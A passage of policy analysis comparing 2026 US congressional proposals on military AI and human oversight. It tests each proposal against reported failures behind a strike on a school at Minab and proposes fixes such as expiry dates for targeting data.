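On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI quickly and to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

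### The main proposals

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March, according to MeriTalk. It would prohibit the military from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, conduct mass surveillance of Americans, or operate lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement. Her office's summary of the bill otherwise calls on the Pentagon to develop and field AI "at speed and at scale".

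Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June, goes well beyond weapons. It would create a category of "high-consequence" uses of AI, including "intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations", which is a close description of Maven. For each such use, the Pentagon would have to:

- test the software in realistic conditions and complete a legal review
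- document its known limitations and the ways it can fail
- keep logs that investigators can examine later
- name the people accountable for decisions, and train them
- get written approval from an under secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone more senior.

The bill would also require the Pentagon to notify the Armed Services Committees 15 days before it first deployed a new category of high-consequence AI. Congress would have to pass a joint resolution before the Pentagon could use fully autonomous weapons. Michael Klare told Responsible Statecraft that the bill was "ambitious" because it sets a broad framework for military AI.

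Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, followed on 4 June with the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which he worked on with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat. The bill applies to autonomous weapons and to any Pentagon "artificial intelligence capability". Commanders and operators would have to be able to understand what a system is doing, supervise it and stop it. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how each system selects targets, and collect reports of failures and near misses in a central repository modelled on aviation safety reporting.

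Unlike the other bills, Kelly's would also create a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Office under the defense secretary. The office would coordinate investigations, report to Congress and oversee how planners and targeting staff protect civilians.

Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, introduced on 8 June, has the most relevant technical requirement. Systems that use AI to recommend or prioritize targets would have to show operators, in real time or close to it, "the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon". The bill would also make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed to choosing the target.

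In the House, Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act on 17 July. Barrett is a Republican, and Jacobs helped lead the March letter about Minab. Their bill would prohibit intentionally lethal strikes by autonomous or AI-enabled weapons without "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Jacobs warned of "calculations made on faulty data", and a supporter from the campaign group Win Without War warned of "rubber-stamp approvals". Both warnings fit the reports about Minab, but the bill's main rule applies to weapons.

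The House Armed Services Committee took a different approach in its defense bill, which it approved on 4 June after debates about the Iran war, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The bill would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that helps people make decisions about using force, including software for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". Weaponeering means choosing the type and number of weapons for a target. Clark called the extension a "big change".

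### What is still in the defense bill

Neither chamber seems to have passed any of these bills as a standalone measure. Their best chance is the annual defense bill, which the House has passed but the Senate has not. The Senate committee approved a draft on 10 June and sent it to the full Senate on 15 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Senate leaders moved to start floor debate but withdrew the motion on 23 July, according to BillTrack50's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

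In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill the House had passed with the Senate committee's draft, which was still the Senate's latest version. No compromise between the two appears to be public.

| Provision | Proposed by | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| "Human judgment" rule written into law | Kelly and others | In the Senate draft |
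| Records of how systems select targets | Kelly, Schiff | In the Senate draft |
| Repository of failures and near misses | Kelly, Schiff | In the Senate draft |
| Ban on AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons | Slotkin and others | In the Senate draft |
| Rules for AI used in planning and targeting | House committee | In the House committee's bill, and probably in the version the House passed |
| Civilian harm office | Kelly | Unclear |
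| Senior approval of "high-consequence" uses | Gillibrand | No sign of it in either version |
| Feedback to operators on data quality | Schiff | No sign of it in either version |
| "Meaningful human oversight" of AI-enabled weapons | Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | No sign of it in either version |

Accounts differ on the origin of the Senate text. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe it as an amendment by Kelly that the committee adopted. The Arms Control Association reports that it mostly follows a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but includes substantial parts of Kelly's. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which makes it more likely to survive. Kelly voted against the whole defense bill, citing its cost and the administration's lack of transparency.

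The Senate draft would largely turn existing policy into law, so Hegseth could no longer remove the requirement for human judgment when he updates the directive. The committee also encouraged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so the draft is far from the ban some campaigners want.

### Do these rules apply to a strike that people approved?

The Tomahawk was at most a semi-autonomous weapon under the bills' definitions, because people chose its target in advance. Neither Slotkin's ban on autonomous weapons nor Gillibrand's requirement for a joint resolution would therefore have applied.

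Maven is harder to classify. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes wide disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means and recommends updating the Pentagon's definitions. Whether some of these rules cover Maven could depend on which definition is used. Schiff's bill, for example, applies to weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as "prioritizing selected targets", which Maven performs. But Pentagon lawyers could argue that Maven is planning software, not a weapon, and that the Tomahawk is a weapon but does not recommend targets.

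Gillibrand and Kelly avoid much of this problem by covering AI more broadly. The House committee's order avoids it almost completely by covering software that can "materially influence" a decision to use force, which would include Maven's rankings.

Applying a rule to Maven would not necessarily have changed the outcome, because a rule that only gives people the chance to use judgment cannot ensure that they use it well. Kelly's bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability to understand, supervise and stop the use of force. The officers who approved the strike probably had that ability. They could have asked for a recent satellite image or left the target off the list, but according to the leaks, they didn't check the information they had.

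Gillibrand's rule that AI may not replace "accountable human judgment" has the same problem. People made the decision at Minab, so the Pentagon could say it had already complied.

### Testing the proposals against the failures at Minab

The table shows whether each rule would have helped with the five failures reported at Minab: the outdated database entry, the analyst's note that never reached the database, the bypassed warnings, and the shortages of time and civilian-protection staff. It assumes that each rule was in force well before the war and that the Pentagon followed it. "Possibly" means the rule could have helped with that failure, not that it would have prevented the strike.

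| Rule | Outdated entry | Analyst's note | Bypassed warnings | Too little time | Too few staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Slotkin's bill | No | No | No | No | No |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs' bill | No | No | No | Possibly | No |
| Gillibrand's bill | No | No | Possibly | No | No |
| Kelly's bill, as introduced | No | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Schiff's bill | Possibly | No | No | Possibly | No |
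| Senate committee's draft | No | No | No | No | Unclear |
| House committee's order | Possibly | No | Possibly | Possibly | No |

Schiff's requirement for feedback on data quality could have revealed how old the entry was. But alerts about old intelligence reportedly already existed, and commanders went ahead anyway. Another alert might have reached people who had not seen the first ones, but it would not have stopped someone willing to ignore it.

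Gillibrand's bill would do more about this because it requires procedures for passing doubts up the chain for human review. Those procedures would have given an officer who saw a warning a clear way to send the target back. The bill also requires documentation of the software's limitations, which could have corrected the assumption of staff who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

The senior official in Gillibrand's bill would approve the use of Maven as a whole and would not look at individual targets. That official could have approved excellent software without learning that a building in Minab had become a school.

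None of the proposals would have connected the analyst's note to the database. Kelly's bill would let operators report concerns without fear of reprisal, but only concerns about the reliability of systems or how people interact with them, and the analyst's concern was about a building. Rules about AI could also easily not cover the database or the tool in which the analyst recorded the concern, because neither needed to contain any AI.

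Most of the bills also do little to ensure that operators have enough time to assess a recommendation. Under Schiff's bill, tests "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and reject a recommendation, so the Pentagon could leave this out. Beyer and his colleagues would require "meaningful" oversight, which could imply a minimum amount of time, but only if the Pentagon or a court interpreted the word that way. Even then, the Pentagon might be able to comply by using the alternative in their rule, a human decision-maker in the loop.

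The House committee's order looks best in the table mainly because it specifies so little. It covers target development, the stage at which the mistake seems to have occurred, but the Pentagon would write the actual rules. Officials could require a recent image of every building, or they could simply repeat that staff should exercise appropriate judgment, which would have changed very little.

The proposals would be more useful after a strike than before one. Mandatory records of target selection and of users' actions would help investigators establish what happened. A repository of near misses could also reveal other outdated entries before they led to a strike. But the repository would depend on staff noticing errors, and this one seems to have gone uncorrected for years.

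### Fixing the failures more directly

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who argued that some people had failed to update a database and others had "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". If Baker is right, Congress could do more by regulating the information in the database than by regulating the weapons.

One option is an expiry date for target information. Each building's entry would record when an analyst last confirmed its use. After a set period, such as a year, planners could not put the building on a strike list until someone had checked its use again. A commander could override this rule for an urgent reason, but would have to sign a written explanation.

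This lock would have directly addressed the school's outdated entry, and it would have been harder to ignore than a warning. Amnesty International USA's *Recommendations for FY27 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) Markup* (2026), a June letter to the House committee, pointed out that news outlets and other organisations had quickly established that the school was separate from the compound. The US military has better images and more analysts, so it could presumably have done the same.

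Checking the sites would probably take a manageable number of analysts. US forces struck about 13,000 sites in the first 38 days. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare old and new images of a site, checking that many would take 6,500 hours, or about a year for four full-time analysts. At four hours per site, which would also allow a search of maps and websites, finishing in a year would take about 29 analysts. The real database covers many countries and is much larger, but the Pentagon could start with the sites it is most likely to attack.

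An expiry date could still fail if reviewers simply renewed old entries, as they may have done at Minab. A useful rule would require reviewers to attach a recent image and record the evidence of current use for each building, not just for the compound as a whole.

Congress could also require the military to link its databases. If an analyst recorded in any system that a target might be a school or hospital, the targeting database would automatically block an attack until someone had resolved the question. The analyst's note would then have had a good chance of preventing the strike, even if the analyst didn't know the building was a target. The main drawback would be false alarms, since some notes would be wrong and each would need a review.

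Restoring CHMR staff would help less predictably, since even a full team could not have examined every target closely. Kelly's bill would put its proposed office in the Pentagon and sets no minimum number of staff for it or for CENTCOM. A minimum for each regional command would put specialists closer to the planners, and Congress could easily check whether the Pentagon had met it.

These measures would work best together. The lock seems most likely to have prevented the strike, because it would have worked even if the analyst had never written the note and no CHMR specialist had examined the site. But the missiles could still have hit the school if a commander had overridden the lock to save time or a reviewer had carelessly renewed the entry.

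Negotiators on this year's defense bill could still add such rules by requiring the House committee's new guidelines to set a maximum age for target information. That would make a vague order much more specific without creating a new programme. Just Security also found "important gaps" in how the proposals before Congress would protect civilians.

### Would the Pentagon follow the rules?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a report in October on how the Pentagon applies its guidelines for responsible AI. Pentagon officials said that projects with AI capabilities did not always follow the guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, NPR). The projects the GAO surveyed included systems for recognising targets and detecting camouflaged ones.

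This is only indirect evidence about Minab, because it concerns the Pentagon's AI projects in general and does not show that anyone broke a guideline when using Maven. But it weakens the argument that existing policy is enough. If the Pentagon does not consistently follow the guidelines it already has, adding more may achieve little.

Writing the guidelines into law might make officials take them more seriously. Schiff's bill would do this for the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and its 2022 plan for applying them. The bill refers to the versions in force on 1 January 2025, so Hegseth could not avoid the requirement by rewriting either document.

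But an inspector general's review of civilian protection found that the Pentagon does not always follow laws either. The law of armed conflict already applied at Minab, so the Senate draft's general duty to obey it would add little.

Enforcement also depends on money and staff. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure autonomous and AI systems work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association reported that the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

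Specific requirements are easier to enforce than broad principles. A committee can count CHMR staff or ask what share of target entries are out of date, but it is much harder to measure whether officers are exercising appropriate judgment.

### Would new rules slow the military down?

The administration's main objection to regulation is that it would slow the adoption of AI. On 2 June, the day Gillibrand proposed her rules, Trump signed an executive order that called for AI to be "deployed rapidly" against threats to the United States. It credited American leadership in AI partly to the country's refusal to accept "overly burdensome regulation" (Defense One, 2026). Three days later he issued the memorandum on military AI, which directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt it faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

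Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general and former chief information officer, supports oversight of AI in target planning. But he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. A law can take years to change, while developers may update software every few weeks.

Slow approvals could even delay safety improvements, such as the changes the military reportedly made to Maven after the Minab strike. Kelly's bill would require new tests after any significant software update, but only for autonomous weapons that work without human supervision. If Congress applied the same rule to Maven, staff might have to keep using an older, less safe version while they waited for the tests. Congress could avoid this by letting the military install urgent safety fixes first and test them soon afterwards.

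The bills would otherwise cause less delay than the objection suggests. Gillibrand's approval process covers each use of AI, not each strike, so commanders would not have to seek Washington's approval during a battle. In extraordinary circumstances, the Pentagon could notify Congress up to 48 hours after deploying a system. Kelly's bill would not prohibit human-supervised weapons that intercept incoming threats, and Schiff's would exempt many defensive systems from advance review.

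Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said troops "have to be very careful" with AI, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. He said people must be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

Analysts could do most of the checking of fixed targets in peacetime. An analyst could have updated the school's entry at any time in the previous ten years without slowing the campaign. Rechecking old entries would also help the military fight, because it would waste fewer missiles on buildings the enemy left years ago.
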